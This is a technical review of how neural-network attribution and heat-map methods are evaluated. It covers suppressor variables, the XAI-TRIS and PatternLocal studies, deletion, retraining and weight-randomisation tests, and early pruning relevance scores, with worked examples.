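In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) made the problem nonlinear and, in one case, varied the signal's position. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped and L-shaped pieces, each built from four square blocks.

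| Problem | What separates the classes | Pixels that count as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T at the top left or an L at the bottom right | Both positions |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, which scale the background instead of adding to it | Both positions |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, with equal signs in one class and opposite signs in the other | Both positions |
| Moved or rotated | One shape, anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90° | The shape in that image |

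Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, keeping only settings where test accuracy reached about 80%. The image background was white noise, the same noise smoothed so that nearby pixels correlate, or a photograph. In the linear and multiplicative problems, the positions where a T or an L can appear both count as relevant, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L.

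Their two main scores measured how well a map's importance matched the relevant pixels. The first was the share of the map's total importance that falls on those pixels. The second was based on the earth mover's distance, which treats importance as a pile of earth and measures how far it has to be moved, on average, to match them.

In most cases the maps were worse in correlated noise than in white noise, although the classifiers often did better. In the linear problem, the linear classifier reached 100% accuracy in correlated noise with a signal weight of 0.02, but only 89.7% in white noise with a weight of 0.03. Classifiers can easily cancel smooth noise using neighbouring pixels, and doing so creates suppressors.

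Clark and colleagues chose the signal weight separately for each background, though, so comparing backgrounds doesn't isolate the effect of the background. For the moved shapes, where false positives rose most, the weight was 0.575 in white noise and 0.375 in correlated noise. Some of the drop could come from the weaker signal.

No method was best overall. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear problem and best on XOR, but worse on moved shapes than on fixed ones. Clark and colleagues observe that these methods tend to reproduce the shapes of both classes. In the XOR images, both shapes are always present in fixed positions, so reproducing both is correct. When the shapes move, a pattern averaged over the dataset can't match their position in each image. The XOR result covers only the fully connected network, because the convolutional networks had trouble converging in the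 software the pattern methods required.

The results also depended on the network. On moved shapes in correlated noise, the fully connected network reached 99.5% accuracy and the convolutional network 100%, but several methods produced much better maps for the convolutional network. Either the methods work better on that network or the two networks use different pixels. The benchmark can't show which, because its ground truth describes the data and not the network.

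### Why edge filters did well

Clark and colleagues also scored maps computed without using the classifier, including two standard edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters. The Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods on XOR and on moved shapes when the noise was correlated.

This is mostly because of the images. A common Laplace filter multiplies a pixel by four and subtracts its four neighbours, so its output is close to zero where the image changes slowly. The standard deviation of the output is about 4.5 times that of the input for white noise, but only about 0.014 times for noise smoothed as in XAI-TRIS, with a Gaussian 10 pixels wide. The shapes have much sharper edges than this background, and the moved shapes also had a strong signal, so the filter marks their outlines and very little else.

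The linear problem is harder for the filter because half of the relevant pixels belong to a shape that isn't in the image. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the moved-shape results for a similar reason, as real objects rarely stand out so clearly.

Still, the result reflects badly on attribution methods. An outline scored worst of the four idealised maps that Clark and colleagues tried on the earth mover's score, yet many methods couldn't beat a map close to an outline. The result also means a good score on these images isn't enough to show that a map reflects anything the network learned.

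### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tried to keep the pattern's resistance to suppressors while letting the map change from image to image. Their method, PatternLocal, works as follows:

1. Choose an input x* to explain. Optionally, simplify it, for example by grouping pixels into patches called superpixels.
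2. Fit a linear surrogate with weights w that approximates the network near x*. LIME does this by perturbing the input and recording how the output changes.
3. Compute the surrogate's output, ỹ = w·x, for the training examples. Weight each example by a kernel, a function that falls with distance from x*.
4. Regress each input on ỹ over these weighted examples. The slopes are the local pattern.

With a penalty λ on the squared size of the slopes, the result is

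a = Cov_local[x, ỹ] / (Var_local[ỹ] + λ)

where both quantities use the kernel weights. Gjølbye and colleagues regress on the surrogate's output and not on the true label, since a map based on the label would describe the task and leave the model out. The denominator is the same for every input, so λ changes the size of the map but not the ranking.

They illustrate the method with three inputs:

x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d

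The label is y = sign(s1·s2). The signals s1 and s2 are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and d is independent Gaussian noise. A classifier can recover s1·s2 exactly as (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), so x3 is useful only for cancelling noise.

The gradient of this product at a given point is

w = (s2, s1, s1 − s2)

so x3 gets a nonzero weight unless s1 = s2. At s1 = 1 and s2 = −1, the gradient is (−1, 1, 2), and the suppressor looks twice as important as either of the other inputs. (Passing the product through a smooth approximation to the sign function, as Gjølbye and colleagues do, multiplies all three entries by the same number.)

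An ordinary pattern for the whole dataset cannot show which inputs are relevant here. The covariance of s1·s2 with each input is zero because the effect of s1 changes direction with the sign of s2. With local weights, the noise cancels, giving ỹ = −x1 + x2 + 2·x3 = −s1 + s2. The covariances of ỹ with the three inputs over the whole dataset are −1, 1 and 0, so the pattern correctly leaves out x3.

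### The kernel in the proof

Gjølbye and colleagues claim to prove that PatternLocal assigns zero to x3 for any kernel that depends only on distance. But their proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and weighting the examples by a kernel changes those covariances.

Suppose the kernel is Gaussian with width h. The weighted data are then Gaussian too, and their covariance matrix is

Cov_local = (Cov(x)⁻¹ + I/h²)⁻¹

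where I is the identity matrix. If d has variance 1, then x3 has a variance of 1 over the whole dataset and covariances of 1 and −1 with x1 and x2. With h = 1, these become 1/3, 1/6 and −1/6. They no longer shrink to zero when combined with the weights (−1, 1, 2): the covariance of x3 with ỹ is −1/6 − 1/6 + 2/3 = 1/3. The covariances for x1 and x2 are −1/3 and 1/3, so all three inputs get equal importance.

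At this point, the size of x3's entry relative to either of the others is 2/(h² + 1):

| Kernel width h | Importance of x3 relative to x1 or x2 |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 0 |

As the kernel narrows, the local covariance matrix approaches h² times the identity, so the inputs are locally uncorrelated with equal variances. The pattern of any linear neuron with such inputs points along its weights, so PatternLocal reduces to the gradient in this limit.

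The covariance formula also assumes that the weighted inputs average to zero, but near a typical x* they average to something close to x*. The regression that Gjølbye and colleagues define has no intercept to correct for this, so a narrow kernel gives x*/(w·x*), which is the input rescaled. For s1 = 1, s2 = −1 and d = 2, that is (−1.5, 1.5, −1), so the method again assigns relevance to the suppressor.

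The method can still work despite both problems, because the surrogate and the pattern can have different kernel widths. The weights can come from close to x* and the covariances from a much wider region. In the example this works perfectly, because d enters the inputs in the same way everywhere. Gjølbye and colleagues' simulation with 2,500 points gave x3 almost no importance, which is what a wide kernel would produce. If the noise entered the inputs differently in different regions, a wide kernel would average over the differences and could fail.

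### PatternLocal on images

On XAI-TRIS, Gjølbye and colleagues compared PatternLocal with LIME, gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, two other gradient-based methods, and the Sobel and Laplace edge filters. For the fully connected network, PatternLocal was clearly best on XOR in both kinds of noise and on moved shapes in white noise. On moved shapes in correlated noise, it was much better than the other attribution methods but equal to or worse than the edge filters.

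Shapes whose position varies between images are difficult for any method that learns from other images. To estimate a pattern at a given position, PatternLocal needs similar images with a shape in that position, and there may be few of them. Gjølbye and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs roughly aligned images, such as medical scans rather than holiday photographs.

Their best evidence about suppressors comes from a separate experiment on XOR. The signal weight changed in the original benchmark, so here they kept it at 0.2 and gradually replaced white noise with correlated noise. Every other method got worse as the noise became more correlated, while PatternLocal stayed about the same.

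The tuning in these comparisons favours PatternLocal. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings on validation images by minimising the earth mover's distance to the true pixels, which aren't known when explaining a real network. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and the plain gradient and DeepLIFT had none. The comparisons also left out PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which had done best on XOR in the original benchmark.

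The second dataset consists of brain scans with three to five artificial lesions each. A convolutional network had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones, and the lesion pixels count as relevant. Both scores below measure error, so lower is better. The distance is given as a fraction of the longest distance in the image, and the misplaced share is the proportion of importance that falls outside the lesions. The last two columns include only regions with importance above 0.9 out of 1.

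| Method | Distance, whole map | Misplaced share, whole map | Distance, above 0.9 | Misplaced share, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 0.897 | 0.171 | 0.569 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

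On whole maps, PatternLocal beat only LIME. Its distance was 0.166, so in a scan 128 pixels wide, the importance was on average about 30 pixels from where it should have been. Only 3% of the importance was on the lesions.

Thresholding improves PatternLocal's distance, making it the best in its column, but integrated gradients had already reached 0.101 without a threshold. After thresholding, integrated gradients also put far more of its importance on the lesions, although its results varied widely between scans (standard deviation 0.43). Gjølbye and colleagues reasonably argue that people look only at the most important regions, but these numbers don't support their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both datasets.

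### Association with the target or effect on the output

In the linear test, the gradient gets a mediocre score even though it describes exactly how the classifier responds to its inputs. The score is mediocre only because the benchmark defines relevant inputs as those statistically associated with the target.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, defend this definition. They say an attribution method has the statistical association property if a nonzero score for an input always means that the input is associated with the target. They claim only that most uses of explanations require this property, not that it is enough for a good explanation.

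They argue that a heat map can mislead its readers. Suppose a disease raises a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A good classifier uses sex to correct the marker. A doctor who sees "sex" marked as highly relevant may conclude that sex affects the risk of disease, which is false, or that the classifier is biased and can't be trusted. A scientist looking for causes, or a patient looking for something to change, could be misled in the same way.

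Other researchers want attributions to describe the model. Sundararajan and colleagues require that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. In the earlier two-input example, with x1 = y + e, x2 = e and weights (1, −1), the inputs (2.5, 2) and (2.5, 0) differ only in x2, and their outputs are 0.5 and 2.5, so x2 must get a nonzero score. The association property requires a score of zero because x2 is independent of y, so no attribution method can satisfy both requirements.

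In a debate about Shapley values, Janzing and colleagues (2020) also lean towards judging an input's relevance by how the model uses it. Computing Shapley values requires filling in the inputs that are "missing" at each step. According to Wilming and colleagues, Janzing and colleagues favour drawing the missing values independently of the known inputs, and argue that drawing them conditionally is flawed. Conditional filling can give credit to an input with a weight of zero simply because it correlates with one that the model uses.

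It doesn't remove suppressors either. For the input (2.5, 2), where y and e are Gaussian with variance 1, unconditional filling gives (2.5, −2) and conditional filling gives (0.875, −0.375).

Much of the disagreement is about what it means to change an input. If the noise e itself rises by 1, x1 and x2 both rise by 1 and the output stays the same. If a faulty sensor adds 1 to x2 alone, the output falls by 1. Haufe and colleagues have the first kind of change in mind when they question whether a model that cancels a suppressor "uses" it. Someone checking what happens when a sensor fails, or when the noise no longer reaches both inputs equally, needs to know about the second kind, so a faithful account of the model for that person has to list x2.

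Those who define relevance by association have a further problem with their own XOR tests. In PatternLocal's example, none of the three inputs is associated with the label on its own. Knowing x1 doesn't help predict the sign of s1·s2, because s2 is equally likely to be positive or negative. Similarly, each relevant pixel in the XOR images is bright as often as it is dark in both classes. Clark and colleagues say that their relevant pixels match the definition by association, but for XOR they don't. Read literally, the association property would rule out giving importance to any input in these tests.

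Wilming and colleagues foresaw that the information about the target might lie only in the dependencies between inputs, and they left a better definition of relevance for later. One fix is to call an input relevant if it belongs to a smallest possible set of inputs jointly associated with the target. In PatternLocal's example that set is x1 and x2, so x3 is still excluded. In the two-input example the set is x1 alone.

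This works less well if the noise hides the signal completely. Suppose y and e are independent random bits, x1 is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, and x2 = e. Neither input alone gives any information about y, but together they determine it. Both are relevant by the repaired definition, although x2 is pure noise. The data alone give no reason to call one of them the signal and the other the suppressor.

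Each side accepts that the other's question is sometimes the right one. Wilming and colleagues grant that influence on the output is useful for debugging, and Haufe and colleagues add that a developer may want to know every input the model uses in order to remove the rest. On the other side, Wilming and colleagues report that Agarwal and colleagues (2022) describe their own benchmark, which also uses synthetic data, as mainly a way to understand a model's internal mechanics.

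Wilming and colleagues also suggest keeping only the inputs that are associated with the target and also influence the model. For a single linear neuron, PatternAttribution already does something close to this, because it gives an input zero relevance if either its weight or its pattern entry is zero. The resulting list is useful to a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry the signal and contribute to the prediction, but not to the engineer with the faulty sensor, because it would omit that sensor.

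## Tests that delete inputs or randomise weights

Unlike synthetic images, real photographs have no correct answer to score a heat map against, so researchers use two other tests. In a deletion test, they delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how fast the network's confidence falls. In a randomisation test, they replace trained weights with random ones and check whether the map changes. PatternAttribution did very well on the deletion test but badly on the randomisation test. Both tests concern the relevance of inputs to the output.

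### Deleting patches

Kindermans and colleagues ran a deletion test on VGG-16, the image classifier for which they had fitted their patterns:

1. Compute a heat map for the class that the network chose.
2. Divide the image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and add up the attributions in each patch.
3. Replace the patch that has the highest total with its mean colour.
4. Record the softmax probability of the class, then move on to the next patch, for 100 steps.

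The faster the probability falls, the better the map. The images were 224 pixels wide, so 100 patches cover about 16% of each image. The test doesn't check how a map ranks the rest of the image.

| Place | Order of the patches |
|---|---|
| 5 (worst) | Random |
| 4 | Linear pattern |
| 3 | Weight direction (the w²-rule) |
| 2 | Whole input (the z-rule, or gradient times input) |
| 1 (best) | Two-component pattern (PatternAttribution) |

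The whole input did only slightly better than the weight direction, but the two-component pattern did far better than everything else. The comparison did not include the plain gradient.

### Why the linear pattern did badly

The linear pattern's fourth place is surprising. Its heat map was worse than the weight direction's, although it had done far better on ρ, the score for single neurons.

The dense layers are probably part of the explanation, because the linear pattern left considerable correlation there between the residual and the output. The backward pass starts in these layers, so an error there affects everything below. Errors can also build up from layer to layer. If each of VGG-16's 16 layers sent 90% of its relevance to the right inputs, only 0.9^16, or about 19%, would be sent correctly through all of them. ρ is computed for one neuron at a time, so it can't measure this buildup.

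A high ρ doesn't guarantee a good attribution, even for one neuron. The earlier ReLU neuron with weights (1, −1) has its signal in x1 when it fires and in x2 when it doesn't. Over all inputs, the linear and two-component patterns both get a perfect ρ of 1. But when the neuron fires with y = 3 and e = 1, the input is (4, 1), and the linear pattern gives the attribution (1.5, 1.5) while the two-component pattern gives (3, 0). Deletion reveals the linear pattern's mistake, because setting x1 to zero turns the neuron off, while setting x2 to zero raises its output to 4.

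This conflict narrows the support for pattern methods. The proofs by Haufe and colleagues concern the linear pattern in linear models, but the deletion result favours only the two-component version. We therefore can't use the proofs as evidence for the two-component version in a deep network.

### Deleting a suppressor

Deleting a network's suppressors changes its output, because the output depends on them. In the two-input example with weights (1, −1), let y = 0.5 and e = −2. The input is then (−1.5, −2) and the output is 0.5.

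| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-activation product | −1.5 | 2 |
| Pattern attribution | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output after setting this input to zero | 2 | −1.5 |

The product ranks x2 first, and deleting x2 lowers the output to −1.5. The pattern ranks x1 first, and deleting x1 raises the output to 2. The product therefore does better on the deletion test, even though x2 contains only noise. For a linear neuron, the product equals the fall in output when an input is deleted, so no other order can make the output fall faster.

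Ancona and colleagues proposed a related test, Sensitivity-n, which doesn't depend on a single order of deletion. It removes sets of n inputs and compares the change in output with the sum of their attributions. It treats suppressors the same way the deletion test does. In the example, the product predicts every change exactly, but the pattern attribution predicts that removing x1 will lower the output by 0.5, when removing it raises the output by 1.5.

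Wilming and colleagues work out the cost of deletion in their problem with two Gaussian features. They delete a feature by setting its weight to zero and measure how much the squared difference between the label and the output rises on average:

- for the informative feature, 2α − α² + α²s1²(2c² − 1)
- for the suppressor, α²c²s1²

Deleting the suppressor raises the mean squared error because the noise in x1 then reaches the output in full. The variance of that noise in the output is α²s1², compared with α²s1²(1 − c²) when the suppressor cancels some of it. The difference is α²c²s1², which is zero only if the two noises are uncorrelated. With c = 0.8, s1² = 0.8 and s2² = 0.5, the error rises by 1.02 when the informative feature is deleted and by 0.25 when the suppressor is deleted.

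A common alternative to deleting a feature is to shuffle its values among the examples. Shuffling the suppressor increases the error by 0.51, exactly twice as much as deleting it, because the shuffled values add new noise without cancelling the old noise.

Wilming and colleagues therefore reject deletion tests as a substitute for knowing the correct answer, but their conclusion follows only if relevance means association with the target.

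If the objection is right, pattern methods should do badly on deletion tests, yet PatternAttribution won on VGG-16. The use of patches may have protected it. Neighbouring pixels often share noise, so a suppressor is probably in the same patch as the pixel it corrects. If x1 and x2 were in one patch, the product and the pattern attribution would both give that patch a total of 0.5. This could explain why suppressors didn't harm PatternAttribution's score, but not why it won by so much.

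### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Replacing patches with flat colour creates images unlike any in the network's training data. The edges of a flat patch may resemble part of an object, or the network may behave erratically. Some of the drop in the network's confidence can then come from the flat patch itself, a problem that Li and Janson call spoofing.

One remedy is to fill each deleted region with something less artificial. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, used a blurred copy of the image. Guided BackProp and several of the LRP rules they tested did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Guided BackProp computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU.

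*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a more thorough remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR). It deletes the highest-ranked inputs throughout the dataset and trains a new network on the result, so that the deleted areas are familiar to the network. The benchmark repeats the training five times for each method and level of deletion, which takes a lot of computation. On artificial data, accuracy after retraining stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been deleted, when deletion reached the informative features.

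If accuracy falls, the deleted inputs contained information that the rest did not. If it doesn't fall, the deleted inputs may have been useless, or other inputs may contain the same information. When several inputs contain exactly the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are deleted.

Retraining reduces the cost of deleting a suppressor without removing it. In the two-input example, let y and e have variance 1 and measure the mean squared error in recovering y:

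| Deleted input | Error without retraining | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x2, the suppressor | 1 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 2 | 1 |

After losing x2, a retrained neuron halves its weight on x1, which lets in less noise, but it still performs worse than a neuron with both inputs. Retraining also changes what the test measures, since the new network may rely on inputs that the original ignored.

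*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With integrated gradients, Guided BackProp and DeepSHAP, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Removing the pixels chosen by four other methods did reduce accuracy. Two of these methods use an information bottleneck, which blocks as much information as possible and marks what the prediction still needs. The other two, GradCAM and extremal perturbations, did slightly better.

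According to Sixt and colleagues, integrated gradients and Guided BackProp also did worse than a random order in the original ROAR benchmark. Guided BackProp's advantage over integrated gradients in the blurred-image test therefore disappears when the network is retrained.

ROAR is itself biased towards blurry maps. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, smoothing one of the information-bottleneck maps raised its performance to about the level of the two best methods, although smoothing adds no information about the network. A 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD. A likely cause is that neighbouring pixels are similar. If the deleted pixels are scattered, the new network can infer each one from its neighbours, but it can't do this for a large blank area.

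*Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* used ROAR to compare methods including PatternAttribution. The study recorded brain activity from 88 people, 40 of them autistic, while they looked at faces showing one of four emotions. A convolutional network identified the emotion from the recordings with 86% accuracy for the non-autistic group and 93% for the autistic group. The researchers then deleted parts of the recordings according to each method's average map and retrained the network.

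PatternAttribution differed significantly from a baseline when 20% of the recording was deleted (F = 8.35, p = 0.003 for the non-autistic group; F = 7.91, p = 0.009 for the autistic group). When 50% was deleted, removing runs of 47 consecutive samples from one channel reduced accuracy more than removing the individual points that PatternAttribution ranked highest. This fits the idea that ROAR favours large, connected deletions.

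The study's statistical tests compare the methods with baselines, not with each other. Its discussion recommends SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the input, because it is the easiest to implement, but its conclusion describes LRP, PatternNet and PatternAttribution as the more reliable methods. The study therefore does not clearly confirm PatternAttribution's large lead in the VGG-16 test.

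### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) warn against judging heat maps by eye, because the output of an edge detector can look very much like one. If a map stays the same after randomising the network's weights has erased everything it learned, the map can't help anyone find faults in that network.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) uses two tests. The first replaces the trained weights with random values, either in each layer separately or cumulatively from the output layer down. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised them with over 95% accuracy. This network does no better than chance on new images, so a saliency map that reflects the relationship between images and labels should differ from the map for a network trained on the true labels.

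| Method | What happened as the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed |
| GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer | The map changed |
| Gradient times input and integrated gradients | The object stayed visible, but the signed ranking of pixels soon lost all correlation with the original |
| Guided BackProp, alone or combined with GradCAM | The map did not change |

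Gradient times input gives a mixed result because the input also shapes the map. For an input of (10, 1, 0) and a trained gradient of (0.5, −1, 2), the product is (5, −1, 0). If randomisation changes the gradient to (−0.8, 0.6, −1.5), the product becomes (−8, 0.6, 0). Both nonzero entries change sign, but the order by absolute value stays the same. Similarly, a handwritten digit on a black background remains visible in the map whatever the weights are.

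Someone looking only at absolute values could therefore mistake the map of a random network for a real explanation. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, Guided BackProp still gave positive relevance to most of the digit.

Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind the Guided BackProp results. The bug had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug fixed, Guided BackProp's map still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer, which decides between classes.

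### Why later layers stop mattering

Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in many other methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward pass. They traced it to the matrices that these methods multiply together.

Each layer multiplies the relevance coming from above by a matrix of shares. LRP's z⁺-rule, also known as LRP-α1β0, counts only positive contributions, so none of its shares is negative. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, and the second sends 40% and 60%. We can start with all the relevance in the first neuron, to explain "cat", or all in the second, to explain "dog":

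| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

The two explanations become nearly identical because each layer averages them with positive weights. The product of the matrices approaches rank one, so it turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then affect only the scale or sign of the map.

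Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the sequence of matrices has a limit with no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns. The columns of the product form a cone, and each new matrix makes the cone narrower.

A real network has a finite number of layers, so the theorem alone doesn't show that its maps are useless. But in simulations with matrices the size of VGG-16's layers, the product of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast. After seven multiplications, its columns had the same direction to within the computer's rounding error.

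Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If every layer maps (1, 0) to (1, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 1), the two relevance vectors stay perpendicular through any number of layers. The gradient uses signed weights and doesn't converge in this way. Gradient times input, and therefore the z-rule, doesn't either.

DeepLIFT also avoids this convergence. It keeps positive and negative relevance separate, but a negative weight can turn one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too.

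Other LRP rules multiply the positive shares by α and subtract the negative shares multiplied by β, with α − β = 1. These rules still converged with the common choice of α = 2 and β = 1. Setting α = 5 and β = 4 reduced the convergence in VGG-16 but made the maps noisier.

To measure convergence directly, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a high layer with two random vectors, passed both back through the network and computed the cosine similarity between the resulting maps. A similarity of 1 means that the map no longer depends on the direction of the starting vector. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images and five random vectors per image. The methods other than the z-rule and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99, except that convergence was weaker for α = 5 in VGG-16. Even in the small network, the median similarity for the z⁺-rule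 was above 0.999999.

In convolutional layers, they measured the similarity separately at each position. Relevance vectors can therefore point the same way at every position while the amount of relevance still varies across the image. This happened with a mixed method that uses the z-rule in the dense layers and an α-β rule in the layers below. Its maps for VGG-16 changed when the weights were randomised, but mostly by making some regions brighter and others darker, without highlighting different details.

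Another test kept the trained weights and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The structural similarity (SSIM) of the two maps was very close to 1 (identical) for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On one picture of a cat and a dog, the z⁺-rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost the same.

### PatternAttribution fails without a proof

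PatternAttribution's matrices contain products of weights and pattern entries. These products can be negative, so the theorem doesn't apply. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that the matrices must converge, but found that in practice they converged exponentially, though more slowly than those of the z⁺-rule or PatternNet. When they randomised only the last dense layer of VGG-16, the PatternAttribution map kept its structure but switched sign.

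Sixt and colleagues looked for the cause in the singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. If each matrix stretches one direction twice as much as any other, and these directions line up from layer to layer, ten layers stretch that direction 2^10, or 1,024, times as much as any other. The ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest was considerably higher for PatternAttribution's matrices than for the plain weights. To check whether the directions lined up, they computed the same ratio for matrices that combine neighbouring layers. It rose at some layers for PatternAttribution but fell for the plain weights.

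Removing the distractor may contribute to the convergence. In the two-input example, the input (2.5, 2) has an output of 0.5, so the z-rule assigns shares of 5 and −4, while PatternAttribution assigns 1 and 0. Both pairs add up to 1, but using the pattern removes the large negative share along with the noise. If this happens in many neurons, PatternAttribution's matrices will be closer than the z-rule's to the non-negative ones in the theorem.

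The evidence comes from one set of fitted patterns, as Sixt and colleagues acknowledge. Different patterns or a different network could converge more slowly.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder and colleagues noticed that the two kinds of test rank methods differently. Guided BackProp and several LRP rules did better than the gradient-based methods on the deletion test but worse on the randomisation test. They argue that problems with the randomisation test cause this difference, at least when researchers use it to rank methods.

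Their first argument concerns noise. SSIM compares the same patch in two maps, A and B, and one of its factors is

(2σAB + C2) / (σA² + σB² + C2)

where σA² and σB² are the variances within the patch, σAB is the covariance and C2 is a small constant. The test counts low similarity between the original map and the randomised one as good. If both maps are independent noise, σAB is zero on average and the factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and drew random pixels would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their success may come from this.

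Their second argument is that a faithful map should keep part of its structure when only the top layers are randomised, because the lower layers still extract the same features. A pixel that those features don't respond to can't affect the layers above, so its relevance should be zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above layer 12 and computed LRP maps with five sets of random weights. Smooth areas such as grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant, while many outlines stayed relevant.

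Large activations also tend to remain influential after we randomise the weights. Suppose two channels have activations of 10 and 0.1, and we draw their new outgoing weights independently from the same Gaussian with mean zero. The first channel's contribution is then larger in absolute size about 99.4% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising that layer may not change the output much. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the new scores for the 1,000 classes were clearly correlated with the original ones.

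The result depends on other choices too. Binder and colleagues cite work in which integrated gradients passes the test if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. In other work they cite, it passes or fails depending on the task and the network. They still accept that a good map should depend on the network's parameters.

These objections weaken rankings based on SSIM, but they don't explain the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found. Shared lower layers are a good reason for two classes to have similar maps, but not nearly identical ones when the network distinguishes the classes. The cosine test also compares two relevance vectors passing through the same trained network, so it doesn't depend on randomised weights leaving some activations unchanged.

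A map that ignores the class can still do well on deletion tests. Sixt and colleagues point out that standard image datasets usually show one class of object per picture. If a photograph contains only a dog, a map that highlights any prominent object will highlight the dog, and deleting it will reduce the network's confidence. This may partly explain why PatternAttribution succeeded on one test and failed the other. Deletion tests on pictures with several objects, scored separately for each class, would expose the problem better.

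Researchers still use the randomisation test to support new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of its image classifier, found low correlations between the old and new maps, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Binder and colleagues' noise example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow, because maps of random pixels would also give low correlations.

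## Tests that remove neurons

Deleting neurons tests how much each one matters to the output, just as deleting pixels does for inputs. To test one neuron, we set its activation to zero, run the network on a dataset and record how much the error rises. Repeating this for every neuron in a large network is slow, so engineers who shrink networks by removing neurons or weights, which they call pruning, rank them by a score that is faster to compute. Their experiments show how well these scores predict the measured rise in error.

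### The error without a unit

In *Skeletonization* (1989), Mozer and Smolensky give four reasons why a neuron with large outgoing weights may still be unimportant. Its effects on the next layer may cancel out. The neurons it feeds may be close to saturation, or have small outgoing weights themselves. Or its activation may hardly vary, in which case a bias could replace it. They define a neuron's relevance as

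ρ = (error without the neuron) − (error with the neuron)

To estimate this cheaply, imagine a gate a that multiplies the neuron's activation h before the next layer receives it. At a = 1 the neuron works normally, and at a = 0 it is gone. If the error E changed at a constant rate between the two, ρ would be −∂E/∂a, which one backward pass gives for every neuron at once. The next layer receives a·h, so by the chain rule

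ρ ≈ −∂E/∂a = −h·∂E/∂h at a = 1

The 1989 relevance estimate is therefore gradient times activation, with the error in place of the class score and the sign reversed. A first-order Taylor expansion of the error around the current activation, E(0) ≈ E(h) − h·∂E/∂h, gives the same formula, so later papers call it the Taylor score.

Mozer and Smolensky tested it on a small network in which the units to rank were four inputs. Input A always matched the correct output, and the others matched it less reliably or not at all. These are averages over 100 training runs:

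| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the correct output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden neuron | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

A alone decides the sign of the sum, because every input is either −1 or 1 and A's weight is larger than the other three combined. The weights still make B look fairly important because they follow the correlations. The estimate correctly singles out A, but its size is far off, since removing A raised the error by 5.36. The network's activation functions flatten at their extremes, so the slope after training is probably much smaller than the average slope on the way to zero.

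The error function also affects the estimated relevance. If an output misses its target by 0.01, the absolute error has a slope of 1, while the squared error has a slope of 0.02. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network in which one hidden neuron handled a general rule, covering 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and another handled the single exception. With the absolute error, the estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule neuron and 0.17 for the exception neuron. With the squared error, the estimates were 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception neuron ranked higher. The network had learned the exception last, so that case still had the largest error and dominated the gradient.

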